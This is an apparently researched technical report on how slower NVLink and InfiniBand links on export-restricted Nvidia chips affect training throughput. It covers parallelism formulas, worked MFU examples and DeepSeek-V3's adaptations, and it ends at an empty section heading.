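Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model with the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion weights in 96 layers, with a width of 12,288) on 1,536 A100s. They ran 16 copies of the model in parallel, each on 96 chips. They divided each copy into 12 pipeline stages of eight layers, and a tensor-parallel group of eight chips ran each stage. Every step processed 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 96 per copy, and took about 20 seconds.

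The formulas give the following traffic per chip per step:

- Tensor parallelism: 271 GB
- Pipeline parallelism: 9.7 GB
- Data parallelism: 6.8 GB

The developers cut the pipeline traffic to about 1.2 GB. All eight chips in a group hold the same results at the end of a stage, so each one can send a different eighth of them.

The tensor-parallel traffic takes about 0.9 seconds over the A100's NVLink, at 300 GB/s in each direction. Each chip in this cluster also had a 25 GB/s InfiniBand adapter, which would have taken 11 seconds to send the same data, more than half of the step.

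Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChipLight*, found a similar order for a mixture-of-experts model. They simulated training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 1,024 devices, with several ways of dividing the work and several text lengths. Tensor parallelism generally sent the most data. Context parallelism, which splits long sequences across chips, and expert parallelism came next, and data and pipeline parallelism sent the least. The order within each pair depended on the text length.

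The simulation measured traffic volume, not waiting time, and was used to argue for faster optical networks, but the formulas give the same ranking. Tensor and expert parallelism send data in every layer, while pipeline parallelism sends it only between stages and data parallelism only at the end of the step. For the same text, a chip in a tensor-parallel group of eight sends 16/K times as much data per layer as a chip in an expert-parallel group of eight, where K is the number of experts each token uses. With eight experts per token, that is only twice as much, which matches Bai and colleagues' observation that expert traffic was not far below tensor traffic. Developers can keep tensor parallelism inside a server, so in a mixture-of-experts model, expert traffic often fills the slower network between servers.

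### From bytes to step time

The time a transfer takes is roughly the number of bytes a chip sends divided by its bandwidth in one direction, since it can send and receive at the same time. For the whole step:

step time = compute time + communication time − overlap

The overlap is time during which the chip computes and communicates at once. Engineers call the rest of the communication time "exposed", because the chip's arithmetic units are idle while it lasts. Only exposed communication lowers MFU:

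MFU = k ÷ (1 + r)

Here k is the share of its peak that the chip reaches while computing, and r is the exposed communication time divided by the compute time.

A small experiment by Avesani and colleagues shows roughly how well this model works. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, with data parallelism on up to seven machines, each with one GPU, over links of only 1.25 GB/s. With seven machines, the ring formula predicts an all-reduce of about 350 milliseconds, and they measured 340. With two and four machines, it overestimates the time by about a fifth. The whole training step took 460 milliseconds longer on seven machines than on one, so about a quarter of the slowdown came from something other than the all-reduce, perhaps waiting for the slowest machine. The model in this section leaves out such effects, so its results are estimates.

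### One layer on the H100 and H800

In this example, tensor parallelism splits a single layer of the GPT-3-sized model over eight chips, and one sequence of 2,048 tokens runs through it. We assume that the chips reach 60% of their BF16 peak while they compute and that no communication overlaps with computing.

A standard layer has about 12h² weights. At six FLOP per weight, it needs 72h² FLOP per token, and each chip does an eighth of this:

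72 × 12,288² × 2,048 ÷ 8 ≈ 2.78 × 10¹² FLOP per chip

This leaves out the part of attention that grows with sequence length, which would add about 3%. At 60% of 989 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 4.69 milliseconds on either chip.

The results that the chips have to add together take up 2,048 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 50.3 MB. In a group of eight, each all-reduce makes every chip send 1.75 times that amount:

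4 × 1.75 × 50.3 MB ≈ 352 MB per chip

The H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so this takes 0.78 milliseconds. The H800's NVLink carries 200 GB/s, so it takes 1.76 milliseconds. The table also includes the A100 and A800, which carry 300 and 200 GB/s in each direction.

| Chip | Compute (ms) | Communication (ms) | Total (ms) | MFU | Effective TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4.69 | 0.78 | 5.47 | 51% | 509 |
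| H800 | 4.69 | 1.76 | 6.45 | 44% | 431 |
| A100 | 14.87 | 1.17 | 16.04 | 56% | 173 |
| A800 | 14.87 | 1.76 | 16.63 | 54% | 167 |

The layer takes 18% longer on the H800 than on the H100, which is equivalent to losing 15% of effective compute. The difference between the A100 and the A800 is only 4%.

#### Why faster chips lose more

The H800 and A800 have the same NVLink speed, and both spend 1.76 milliseconds communicating. The A800 needs almost 15 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the wait is a small part of its total time. The H800 finishes the arithmetic in less than a third of that time, so it spends a larger share of its total time waiting.

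Dividing the communication time by the compute time gives a general formula for tensor parallelism without overlap:

r = (2/9) × (p − 1) × (k × F) ÷ (h × W)

F is the chip's peak FLOP/s and W is its one-way bandwidth in bytes per second. The ratio rises with F and falls with W. From the A100 to the H100, Nvidia more than tripled arithmetic speed but raised NVLink bandwidth by only 50%. As a result, an A800 has more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than an unrestricted H100, and a higher MFU in this example.

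The H800 also lost a larger share of its bandwidth than the A800 did, 56% compared with a third. If Nvidia had cut the H100's bandwidth by only a third, the layer would have taken 7% longer instead of 18%.

In this example, the H800 leaves a larger share of its peak unused than the A800 but still does 2.6 times as much effective compute, so a low MFU does not make a chip a bad choice.

### Changing the assumptions

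The 18% depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | H100 MFU | H800 MFU | Extra time on H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | 18% |
| Half the width (6,144) | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Links reach 80% of rated speed | 50% | 41% | 22% |
| Chips compute at 80% of peak | 65% | 53% | 23% |
| Tensor-parallel group of 4 | 56% | 52% | 8% |
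| Tensor-parallel group of 16, all on NVLink | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Half the communication overlaps | 55% | 51% | 10% |
| All the communication overlaps | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Slow links leave less arithmetic capacity unused in wide models, because the arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of the width, while the data sent between chips grows only in proportion to the width. A larger batch does not help, because the arithmetic and the tensor-parallel traffic both grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

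The table assumes that the links on both chips deliver 80% of their nominal bandwidth. This is realistic for the H800, since Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek could use about 160 of the chip's 200 GB/s. It may not be exactly right for the H100.

When better software speeds up the matrix multiplications, the wait for a slow link stays the same and takes up a larger share of the total time, as the row in which chips compute at 80% of peak shows.

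#### More chips

A larger tensor-parallel group leaves each chip with less arithmetic, but each chip sends nearly as much data as before. An H800 server has eight chips, so a group of 16 would span two servers. If the whole all-reduce ran at the 50 GB/s of one InfiniBand adapter, MFU would fall to about 14% on both the H800 and the H100, because NVLink would no longer be the bottleneck. Software can avoid most of this loss by adding up the data within each server first, so that each adapter sends an eighth as much. That would raise the H800's MFU to about 31%, still well below the 44% for a group of eight.

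Adding chips through data parallelism runs into a similar limit if the batch stays the same size. The gradients take as long to send as before, but each chip has less text to work on. Narayanan and colleagues measured this with ZeRO-3, a memory-saving form of data parallelism that spreads the weights over all the chips and collects them again when a layer needs them. They kept the batch at 1,536 sequences and estimated the time to train the GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion tokens:

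| A100s | ZeRO-3 alone | Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism combined |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With ZeRO-3 alone, adding the last 768 chips doubled the nominal compute but saved no time. The chips in the combined setup had the same links, so the difference came from how the developers divided the work.

Throughput flattened in the same way for H100 clusters in Bai and colleagues' simulation. It grew in proportion to the number of chips up to a total of about 4 million TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or about 4,000 H100s if they counted BF16 operations, and much more slowly above that.

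### What developers can do about slow links, and what it costs

The formula for r suggests that a developer can recover lost compute by overlapping communication with computing, sending fewer bytes, or dividing the work differently.

#### Overlap

Communication adds no time if it happens while the chip is computing. Data parallelism allows this, since a chip can send the gradients of one layer while it works on the next. *ATP* (2023) explains that in tensor parallelism a chip has to wait for the result of each all-reduce before it can go on.

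Microsoft's *Domino* (2024) addresses this by cutting the batch into independent pieces, so the chip can compute one piece while the results of another are in transit. In the worked example, communication on the H800 takes 38% as long as the arithmetic, so in principle all of it could overlap with the arithmetic and the H800 would match the H100. In practice the chip still has to wait for some communication, and *Lagom* (2026) notes that perfect overlap is difficult even with Domino's method.

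Overlap also adds overhead, because sending data takes up memory bandwidth and some of the chip's processors, and many small matrix multiplications run less efficiently than one large one. In *Compass*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how finely to divide the work on a server with eight Nvidia A6000 GPUs. Four pieces, a common default, was the best choice in only 30% of cases, and a badly chosen number made the operation 57% slower on average than the best number. Choosing the method automatically made training up to 1.42 times as fast as with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. These GPUs communicate partly over PCIe, which is much slower than the H800's NVLink, so there was more waiting time to recover.

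They also tested Flux, software from the Chinese company ByteDance that merges an all-reduce's transfers with the matrix multiplication next to them. Flux's developers report large gains on the A800 and H800, where NVLink connects every chip in a server to every other. On the A6000 server, Flux was often slower than running without overlap, because its communication pattern overloaded the slowest links. Developers who change hardware may therefore have to rewrite their overlap software.

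Even a small amount of exposed communication noticeably slows training. *Balancing Pipeline Parallelism with Vocabulary Parallelism* (2024) describes training a model with 21.5 billion weights on 32 GPUs. Removing the exposed all-reduces from the vocabulary layers, which convert between tokens and vectors, made each step about 11% faster, even though the overlapped all-reduces remained.

#### Sending fewer bytes

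Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the communication time. For an H800, this has the same effect as raising its link bandwidth from 200 to 400 GB/s in each direction, close to the H100's 450. In the example, the H800's MFU rises from 44% to 51%.

Compression reduces precision and adds the work of converting the numbers, which can cancel out the gain. Zhao and colleagues tried an 8-bit logarithmic format that was more accurate than FP8, but gave it up because the conversion could add 50–100% overhead to an all-to-all. *Optimus-CC* (2023) keeps tensor parallelism on NVLink and compresses the data- and pipeline-parallel traffic between servers, where that traffic is often the bottleneck.

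#### Dividing the work differently

A developer can use smaller tensor-parallel groups and compensate with more pipeline stages. Pipeline stages exchange far less data, but a longer pipeline has a larger bubble. The two formulas together show how the best compromise shifts when links get slower.

This example uses the same GPT-3-sized model, with 96 chips per copy and 96 microbatches per step. The table multiplies the slowdown from tensor parallelism by the slowdown from the pipeline bubble, and leaves out pipeline traffic because it is small.

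| Tensor-parallel group | Pipeline stages | Bubble | H100 MFU | H800 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 11% | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 24 | 24% | 45% | 42% |
| 2 | 48 | 49% | 39% | 38% |

Groups of eight are slightly better on the H100, but groups of four are better on the H800. A developer who switches to groups of four on the H800 would need 11% more time than on H100s, instead of 18%.

Narayanan and colleagues describe a way to shrink the bubble as well, by giving each chip several short blocks of layers instead of one long one. Using two blocks per chip halves the bubble but doubles the pipeline traffic. That traffic goes over InfiniBand, which Nvidia did not slow down on the H800, so this is a good trade for developers with restricted chips. It also makes very small tensor-parallel groups more attractive, and DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training altogether.

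## How did DeepSeek train a large model on H800 chips?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism, the method that the H800's slow NVLink hampers most. The main remaining communication problem was the traffic between tokens and experts, most of which had to cross InfiniBand. DeepSeek reduced that traffic, partly by changing which experts a token could use, and sent the rest while the chips were computing.

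### How DeepSeek divided the work

DeepSeek split the model's 61 layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage over 64 chips in eight servers. One copy of this arrangement takes 1,024 chips, so the 2,048-chip cluster had room for two, which DeepSeek combined using data parallelism.

Each layer after the first three has 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. A stage spreads each layer's 256 experts across its 64 chips, four to a chip. Each chip also has its own copy of the rest of the layer, including attention, and runs its own sequences through it.

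DeepSeek probably used so many chips per stage because of memory. The experts, at about 44 million weights each, make up about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. DeepSeek stores every weight and its gradient in a 32-bit format, along with two 16-bit values for updating the weight. At 12 bytes per weight, the whole model takes about 8 TB, and one of the 16 stages takes about 500 GB. A server with eight H800s has 640 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which would have left little room for intermediate results. Eight servers have plenty of room, but then most tokens have to cross the slow network to reach their experts.

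### Training without tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with limited NVLink bandwidth. The formula for r from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the slowdown it would have caused. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers, and a token uses about 600 million weights per layer, close to what a dense layer of that width would have. With eight chips per group, each computing at 60% of its BF16 peak, the exposed communication would take 64% as long as the arithmetic on the H800 and 29% as long on the H100, so each layer would take about 28% longer on the H800 than on the H100. The penalty is larger than the 18% for the GPT-3-sized model because DeepSeek-V3 is narrower.

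Without tensor parallelism, which would also have reduced the memory each chip needed, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It stored many intermediate results in FP8 and discarded some that it could recalculate in the backward pass with what it describes as minor overhead. It also kept a running average of the weights, used to estimate the model's quality during training, in the server's CPU memory.

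DeepSeek still uses the method when it runs the finished model for users, splitting attention across groups of four chips to produce answers faster.

### Eight network cards per server

DeepSeek gave each chip its own 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand card, or eight per server. Zhao and colleagues write that it did this "to compensate" for the reduced NVLink bandwidth.

An H800 has 250 GB/s less NVLink bandwidth in each direction than an H100, and a network card carries only 50 GB/s, so the cards can make up for only a small part of the difference. Nvidia's own H100 servers also have eight 400 Gbit/s cards, so DeepSeek's network between servers was about as fast as that of a typical H100 cluster. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network of this type for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, or $4,400 per chip.

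NVLink is four times as fast as InfiniBand on an H800, down from nine times on an H100. In practice, DeepSeek reached about 160 GB/s over NVLink and 40 GB/s over InfiniBand, which is the same 4:1 ratio. The next adaptation relies on NVLink being faster than InfiniBand.

### Node-limited routing

In an ordinary mixture of experts, a small part of the model called the gate scores every expert for each token, and the token goes to the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of the 256 experts for each token, in addition to the shared one. If those eight experts were on eight different servers, the chip would have to send the token over InfiniBand eight times.

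DeepSeek reduced this in two steps.

#### One crossing per server

The first step was to send a token to each server only once, even if the token needs several experts there. Suppose a token is on chip 3 of server A and needs the experts on chips 1 and 6 of server B. Chip 3 of server A sends one copy over InfiniBand to chip 3 of server B, which forwards it over NVLink to chips 1 and 6. When the experts have finished, chips 1 and 6 send their results to chip 3 of server B, which adds them and returns the sum. InfiniBand carries one transfer in each direction instead of two.

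#### At most four servers

The second step was to limit how many servers a token can reach. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put each group on one server. For each token, the software then chooses experts like this:

1. It adds up the two highest expert scores in each group.
2. It keeps the four groups with the highest sums.
3. It picks the eight highest-scoring experts from the 128 in those four groups.

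The groups' scores use two experts each because eight experts spread evenly over four servers makes two per server.

A token can lose some of its preferred experts this way. In the extreme case, its eight best experts are in eight different groups, so at least four are out of reach and the token has to use lower-scoring ones. If the best experts were scattered at random across the eight groups of 32, they would land in 5.3 groups on average, and in more than four groups about 83% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because the model trains with the limit in place and can learn to put experts that work well together in the same group.

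The limit is part of the model itself. DeepSeek-V3 was trained under it, and the released model chooses its experts by the same rule on any hardware. Limited bandwidth therefore affected what the model computes as well as how fast it trained.

It is unclear how much the routing reduced the model's quality. Zhao and colleagues say they tested how each technique, including the routing, affected accuracy, starting with small models. They give a figure for FP8 but not for the routing.

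DeepSeek later dropped the limit on how many servers a token can reach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two newer mixture-of-experts models without it, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. To keep training efficient, DeepSeek had to redesign how it divides the work among chips. This suggests that the company saw some disadvantage in the limit, although it may have been in flexibility rather than quality.

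### FP8 for tokens on their way to experts

DeepSeek also reduced traffic by sending tokens to the experts in FP8, which takes half as many bytes as BF16. The results return in BF16 because they need more precision, so a round trip takes three bytes per number instead of four. The backward pass works the same way, with gradients sent out in FP8 and returned in BF16.

An 8-bit number can represent only a narrow range of values, so scaling a whole list to fit that range could let a single very large value push most of the others toward zero. DeepSeek therefore splits each token's 7,168 numbers into blocks of 128 and scales each block separately, so an outlier affects only its own block.

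DeepSeek also does the matrix multiplication that follows in FP8, so the numbers need no conversion on arrival. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, and DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2% in a test with long sums. To reduce these errors, its software moves the running totals to a 32-bit format after every 128 products. DeepSeek notes that this frequent data movement still limits efficiency.

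To measure how FP8 affects quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16 on about a trillion tokens. The loss (prediction error during training) with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. The test did not separate the effect of FP8 communication from that of FP8 arithmetic.

### How much traffic remained

The published design is detailed enough to estimate the InfiniBand traffic. A step processes 62.9 million tokens, and each token passes through 58 layers with experts:

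62.9 million tokens × 58 layers ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1.78 million tokens per chip per step, counting each layer separately

For each of these, a chip sends 7,168 numbers to every server the token reaches and receives the same number of results back, in both the forward and backward pass. The table shows how the traffic falls with each change. The second row assumes that a token's experts are scattered at random.

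| Design | Servers or experts reached per token | Bytes per number, out and back | GB per chip per step | Seconds at 40 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message per expert | 8 | 4 | 817 | 20.4 |
| One message per server | 5.3 | 4 | 541 | 13.5 |
| At most four servers | 4 | 4 | 409 | 10.2 |
| FP8 on the way out | 4 | 3 | 307 | 7.7 |

These are slight overestimates, since one of the servers may already hold the token. Without the changes, the expert traffic alone would have kept InfiniBand busy for about 20 seconds, as long as DeepSeek's entire step took, instead of less than 8 seconds.

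A similar estimate for NVLink gives about 610 GB per chip per step, because NVLink has to deliver each token to all of its experts. At 160 GB/s that takes about 3.8 seconds, half as long as the InfiniBand transfers. The two happen at the same time, so InfiniBand is the bottleneck. DeepSeek reached the same conclusion by calculating that, with NVLink at 160 GB/s and InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, a token could use 3.2 experts per server without extra delay. That allows about 13 experts across four servers, and DeepSeek-V3 uses only eight.

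The H800's slow NVLink therefore did not limit the expert traffic in this design. An H100 with the same network cards would have delivered tokens within each server faster but still had to wait for InfiniBand. Of the adaptations so far, only the decision to avoid tensor parallelism directly addressed NVLink, the link that Nvidia slowed down. Node-limited routing and FP8 messages mainly save InfiniBand bandwidth, which is just as scarce on an H100 cluster.

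### DualPipe

DeepSeek reports that expert traffic between servers made communication take about as long as computation. If none of the communication overlapped with computation, r in the previous section's formula would be about 1, and MFU would be half of what it could be.

A chip can't start the experts' arithmetic until the tokens arrive, so it needs unrelated work to do in the meantime.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, gives each chip two microbatches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While the chip calculates attention for one microbatch, the network carries the other's data, and then the microbatches swap roles. DeepSeek says this can completely hide the expert and pipeline traffic behind computation.

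For this to work, every chip needs a steady supply of both forward and backward work. DualPipe provides it by feeding microbatches into the pipeline from both ends. Half enter at the first group of chips and travel to the sixteenth, and the other half travel in the opposite direction. The first group works as stage 1 for half the microbatches and stage 16 for the other half, so it can run a forward pass through stage 1 while it runs a backward pass through stage 16.

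#### The effect on idle time

DualPipe also reduces the pipeline bubble. DeepSeek compares it with two other schedules, where P is the number of pipeline stages:

- 1F1B, a common schedule that alternates forward and backward passes: (P − 1) × (F + B)
- ZB1P, which postpones part of the backward pass to fill gaps: (P − 1) × (F + B − 2W)
- DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W)

F and B are the times one microbatch takes for the forward and backward passes in one stage. W is the part of B spent calculating the gradients of the weights. The chip can postpone this calculation because no other stage needs the result. F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap.

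Some assumed times show where the gain comes from. Let the arithmetic of a forward pass take 1 unit of time and that of a backward pass 2 units, half of it for W. With 16 stages, the bubble is:

| Schedule | No communication | Communication takes as long as arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | 14 | 24.5 |

In the last column, communication adds 1.5 units to each pass, but DualPipe avoids all of this delay when passes overlap. Without communication, DualPipe is hardly better than ZB1P. Its advantage appears when there is a lot of communication, as in a mixture-of-experts model that spans several servers.

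In a training step that DeepSeek measured, communication overlapped with computation during paired forward and backward passes, which took 13.95 of the step's 19.93 seconds, or 70%. Forward and backward work that appears to have run unpaired, without this overlap, took another 3.6 seconds.

#### The cost in memory

In DualPipe, each group of chips works as two different stages and stores the weights of both, so the weights take twice as much memory as in an ordinary pipeline. DeepSeek considered this acceptable because it had spread the experts over so many chips that each held only a small share of the model.

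DeepSeek published the DualPipe code in February 2025. That month, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the duplication can be avoided, because the schedule consists of two mirrored halves. For example, the first and sixteenth groups store the same two stages and do the same work in the same order. Half of the schedule is therefore enough, with each microbatch travelling through the groups and then back again in a V shape. With the same number of chips, each chip then stores half as many weights.

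The new schedule doubles the pipeline traffic, since a microbatch now makes two trips through the groups. Qi and colleagues argue that this matters little because the expert traffic is much larger. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, a chip sends about 20 times as much expert traffic over InfiniBand as pipeline traffic for each token and stage, which supports their argument. DeepSeek added the schedule to its code under the name DualPipeV.

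### Processor cores that only move data

Running communication alongside computation uses some of the chip's processing power. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the processor cores that contain its arithmetic units. DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them, or about 15%, to communication during training.

These 20 cores forward tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy data into and out of the network's buffers, add up the results that return from the experts, and convert numbers between formats. None of this uses the matrix-multiplication units, which account for nearly all of the chip's peak FLOP/s, so those units sit idle. The other 112 cores have a BF16 peak of about 839 TFLOP/s, compared with 989 for the whole chip. DeepSeek-V3's 385 TFLOP/s is 39% of the whole chip's peak and 46% of the 112 cores' peak.

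Reserving 20 of the chip's 132 cores for communication was still worthwhile, even though it gave up 15% of the arithmetic capacity. Suppose a piece of work takes one second of arithmetic on all 132 cores and one second of communication. Doing one after the other takes two seconds. If 112 cores compute while the other 20 handle communication, the work takes about 1.18 seconds, provided the communication finishes in that time. The chip then gets about 1.7 times as much done in the same time.

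DeepSeek worked hard to keep the number of cores handling transfers at 20. It wrote its own low-level code for the transfers and tuned the size of each chunk of data so that the transfers would disturb the other cores less. In both papers, DeepSeek asks chip makers to build separate hardware for these tasks.

The H800's nominal compute does not reflect the 15% loss, because its specification sheet and TPP are based on all 132 cores, including those that forward messages instead of multiplying matrices.

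### The test of two network layouts

The best-known measurements from this cluster, including the 39% MFU, come from an experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran to compare two ways of wiring the InfiniBand network.

DeepSeek's preferred layout is a multi-plane network of eight separate networks. The first chip in every server connects to the first network, the second chip to the second network, and so on. Chips in different positions can't reach each other directly over InfiniBand, so data has to change position inside a server, over NVLink or PCIe. The layout saves money because it needs only two layers of switches. One two-layer network of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 chips, but eight can connect 16,384. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this costs about $4,400 per chip, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network, which would support more chips.

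The alternative was a single-plane layout, in which the eight networks are connected to each other. The researchers rewired the cluster and trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s with each layout:

| Measurement | Multi-plane | Single-plane |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day (billions) | 272.80 | 272.52 |
| Time per step (seconds) | 19.926 | 19.946 |
| Bubble (seconds) | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| MFU, lower triangle of attention | 38.94% | 38.90% |

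The throughputs differ by 0.1%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to normal fluctuations and measurement error. DeepSeek's token routing probably helps to explain why the difference is so small. In the example above, chip 3 of one server sends only to chip 3 of another, so the expert traffic never needs to cross between planes over InfiniBand.

The experiment shows that a developer can use the cheaper layout at this scale without slowing training, but it does not measure how much the H800's slower links reduced training speed, because both runs used the same chips, NVLink speed and network cards. Zhao and colleagues did not train the model on H100s for comparison. Even an H100 run with unchanged software would not fully settle the question, because a developer with faster NVLink might have chosen a different model or brought back tensor parallelism.

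The test also doesn't show how the multi-plane network performs at larger scale. DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 GPUs in a design that could hold eight times as many, and it attributes the smaller deployment to "policy and regulatory constraints".

### Other developers

Much less is public about how other companies trained on the A800 and H800. ByteDance tested its overlap software, Flux, on both chips, but it measured the speed of that one technique, not the efficiency of a complete training run.

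Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is probably a poor comparison because Tencent appears to have trained it on the H20, which has fast links but slow arithmetic, the opposite of the H800. Released in November 2024, it is also a mixture of experts, with 389 billion weights, of which each token uses 52 billion.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) report in *Whack-a-Chip* that the README in Tencent's code repository names the H20 as the training chip. They also examined the code, which uses Nvidia's communication library, ruling out AMD, and BF16, ruling out Nvidia's older chips. It also enables direct transfers between GPUs over InfiniBand, a feature that Nvidia limits to data-center chips. These clues are equally consistent with an H20, A100, A800, H100 or H800, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that code alone can't narrow the list further. The identification therefore depends on the README. Tencent's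 *Hunyuan Large* model card, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does not name a training chip.

Tencent's software was more conventional than DeepSeek's. According to Gupta and colleagues, the training script uses ZeRO-3 through Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, runs eight GPUs per server and trains in BF16. ZeRO-3 is the memory-saving form of data parallelism that stopped scaling in Narayanan and colleagues' test. The H20's full-speed NVLink makes this approach easier within a server than it would be with H800s.

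Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three quarters of the H100's performance, but its BF16 peak is only 15% of the H100's. At six FLOP per active weight, Hunyuan-Large needs about 312 GFLOP per token. Assuming an MFU of 40%, training on a trillion tokens would take about 1.5 million H20-hours, or about ten days on 6,000 chips. DeepSeek used 180,000 H800-hours for the same number of tokens, with a model that needs about a fifth less compute per token. Hunyuan-Large's model card does not give the number of chips or the throughput, which are needed to calculate its actual MFU.

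## How much training throughput does lower chip-to-chip bandwidth cost?

In 2023, the H800 was estimated to take 10% to 30% longer than the H100 on some tasks, and the A800 to have 70% of the A100's performance. The H800 range is plausible and includes the 18% from the earlier worked example, but the A800 figure almost certainly overstates the loss. Developers' published MFU figures can't be used to check these estimates, because they differ for many reasons besides bandwidth. Much deeper cuts to chip-to-chip bandwidth, which two researchers have proposed as a way to verify AI treaties, could slow the largest training runs about a hundredfold.

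### The estimates from 2023

Nvidia said little publicly about how much the slower links would reduce training throughput. When Reuters asked how the H800 differed from the H100, a spokesperson said only that the 800-series products were "fully compliant with export control regulations", according to Tom's Hardware.

TechHQ's *So far, China is standing firm against US sanctions* relays a May 2023 Reuters estimate that the H800 would probably take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. The estimate was a forecast, and the tasks were unspecified.

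The A800 figure appeared the same month. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* (2023) credits it to MyDrivers, a Chinese technology news site, and describes no test or workload. TechPowerUp then estimated the A800's peak FLOP/s as 0.7 times the A100's, which is wrong because the two chips have the same peak.

It is possible to check whether these numbers are plausible, because a slower link lengthens only the part of a training step that chips spend waiting for it:

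extra time = c × (old bandwidth ÷ new bandwidth − 1)

Here c is the share of the step that the unrestricted chip spends waiting for NVLink. The formula assumes that transfers that overlap with computation on the faster link, without adding waiting time, also do so on the slower one. The A100 has 1.5 times the A800's NVLink bandwidth, and the H100 has 2.25 times the H800's. The table shows how much waiting each claim implies.

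| Claim | Extra time | Share of the unrestricted chip's step spent waiting for NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| A800 has 70% of the A100's performance | 43% | 86% |
| H800 takes 10% longer than the H100 | 10% | 8% |
| H800 takes 30% longer than the H100 | 30% | 24% |
| Worked example, H800 | 18% | 14% |
| Worked example, A800 | 4% | 7% |

The A800 claim would require A100s to spend 86% of each step waiting for NVLink, leaving their MFU below 14%, which no competent developer would accept. The A800's links have 67% of the A100's bandwidth, so MyDrivers may have reported a figure for the links as one for the whole chip.

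The H800 claims can be explained with much less time spent waiting for communication. The range of 8% to 24% is roughly what tensor parallelism would produce if communication didn't overlap with computation, depending on the model's width and the size of the groups. The doubled costs are harder to explain by slower communication alone, because an H100 would have to spend 80% of its time waiting, so they may also reflect higher prices.

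Tencent made a more favorable estimate in April 2023, but it compared H800s with the company's older systems, not with H100s. Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023), summarizing the same Reuters report, reports that Tencent expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest AI system from 11 days to four, a speedup of 2.75 times. If the older systems used A800s, the worked example predicts a speedup of about 2.6 times. Chinese companies were therefore getting much faster chips each generation even though the restrictions reduced the gain.

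### Indirect measurements

*FLUX* (2024) measures the speedup from Flux, ByteDance's software for overlapping communication with computation. The tests trained GPT-3 (175 billion weights) and Llama 2 (70 billion weights) on clusters of 128 GPUs, with tensor-parallel groups of eight, eight pipeline stages and two copies of the model. Compared with Megatron-LM, Flux made training up to 1.10 times as fast on H800s, 1.05 times on A100s with NVLink and 1.24 times on A100s with PCIe.

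A speedup of 1.10 times means that the H800s had been losing at least 9% of each step to something that Flux removed. If all of that time was spent waiting for NVLink, the H100's faster links would have saved a little over half of it, so the H800 was at least 5% slower than the same chip with full-speed links. The true penalty was probably larger, because Flux doesn't hide all communication. By the same calculation, Flux's speedups imply that A100s lost at least 5% of each step with NVLink and 19% with PCIe, so the chips with the least bandwidth relative to their compute gained the most. But these figures come from the best result on each cluster, and the speedups don't show how the clusters compare in throughput.

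Another experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effect of bandwidth from that of other hardware differences. *Performance and Power* (2024) reports training a GPT model with 800 million weights on two H100 systems, one of which processed 1.3 times as many tokens per GPU as the other. The paper suggests that the faster system's higher NVLink bandwidth between GPUs is a possible cause. But that system also used the server version of the H100, which may draw more power than the PCIe card in the slower system. Nvidia's specifications list a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the server version and about 756 for the PCIe card. That ratio is also 1.3, so the difference in arithmetic speed could explain the whole gap.

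Simulations can isolate the effect of bandwidth, but their results depend on how the simulated training run divides the work among chips. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) projects the time needed to train a GPT-3-sized model on several generations of chips. In these projections, H100s connected by InfiniBand train about four times as fast as A100s, and connecting the servers with NVLink as well doubles the speed again. Because faster links alone double the speed, the simulated H100s must spend at least half of each step waiting for the network. In the earlier example, which keeps tensor parallelism inside a server, NVLink accounted for only 14% of the H100's step. According to the paper, the choice of parallelism can change the scaling trend considerably, because it changes the ratio of computing to communication.

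#### What a fair comparison would require

A controlled comparison would train the same model on H800s and H100s, with the same software, number of chips, network cards and batch size. It would then need a second round with the division of work tuned separately for each chip. In the earlier example, switching to smaller tensor-parallel groups on the H800 reduced the throughput loss from 18% to 11%, so the first round alone would overstate it.

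None of the published figures above comes from such a test, and Zhao and colleagues ran their controlled experiment only on H800s.

### Published MFU figures

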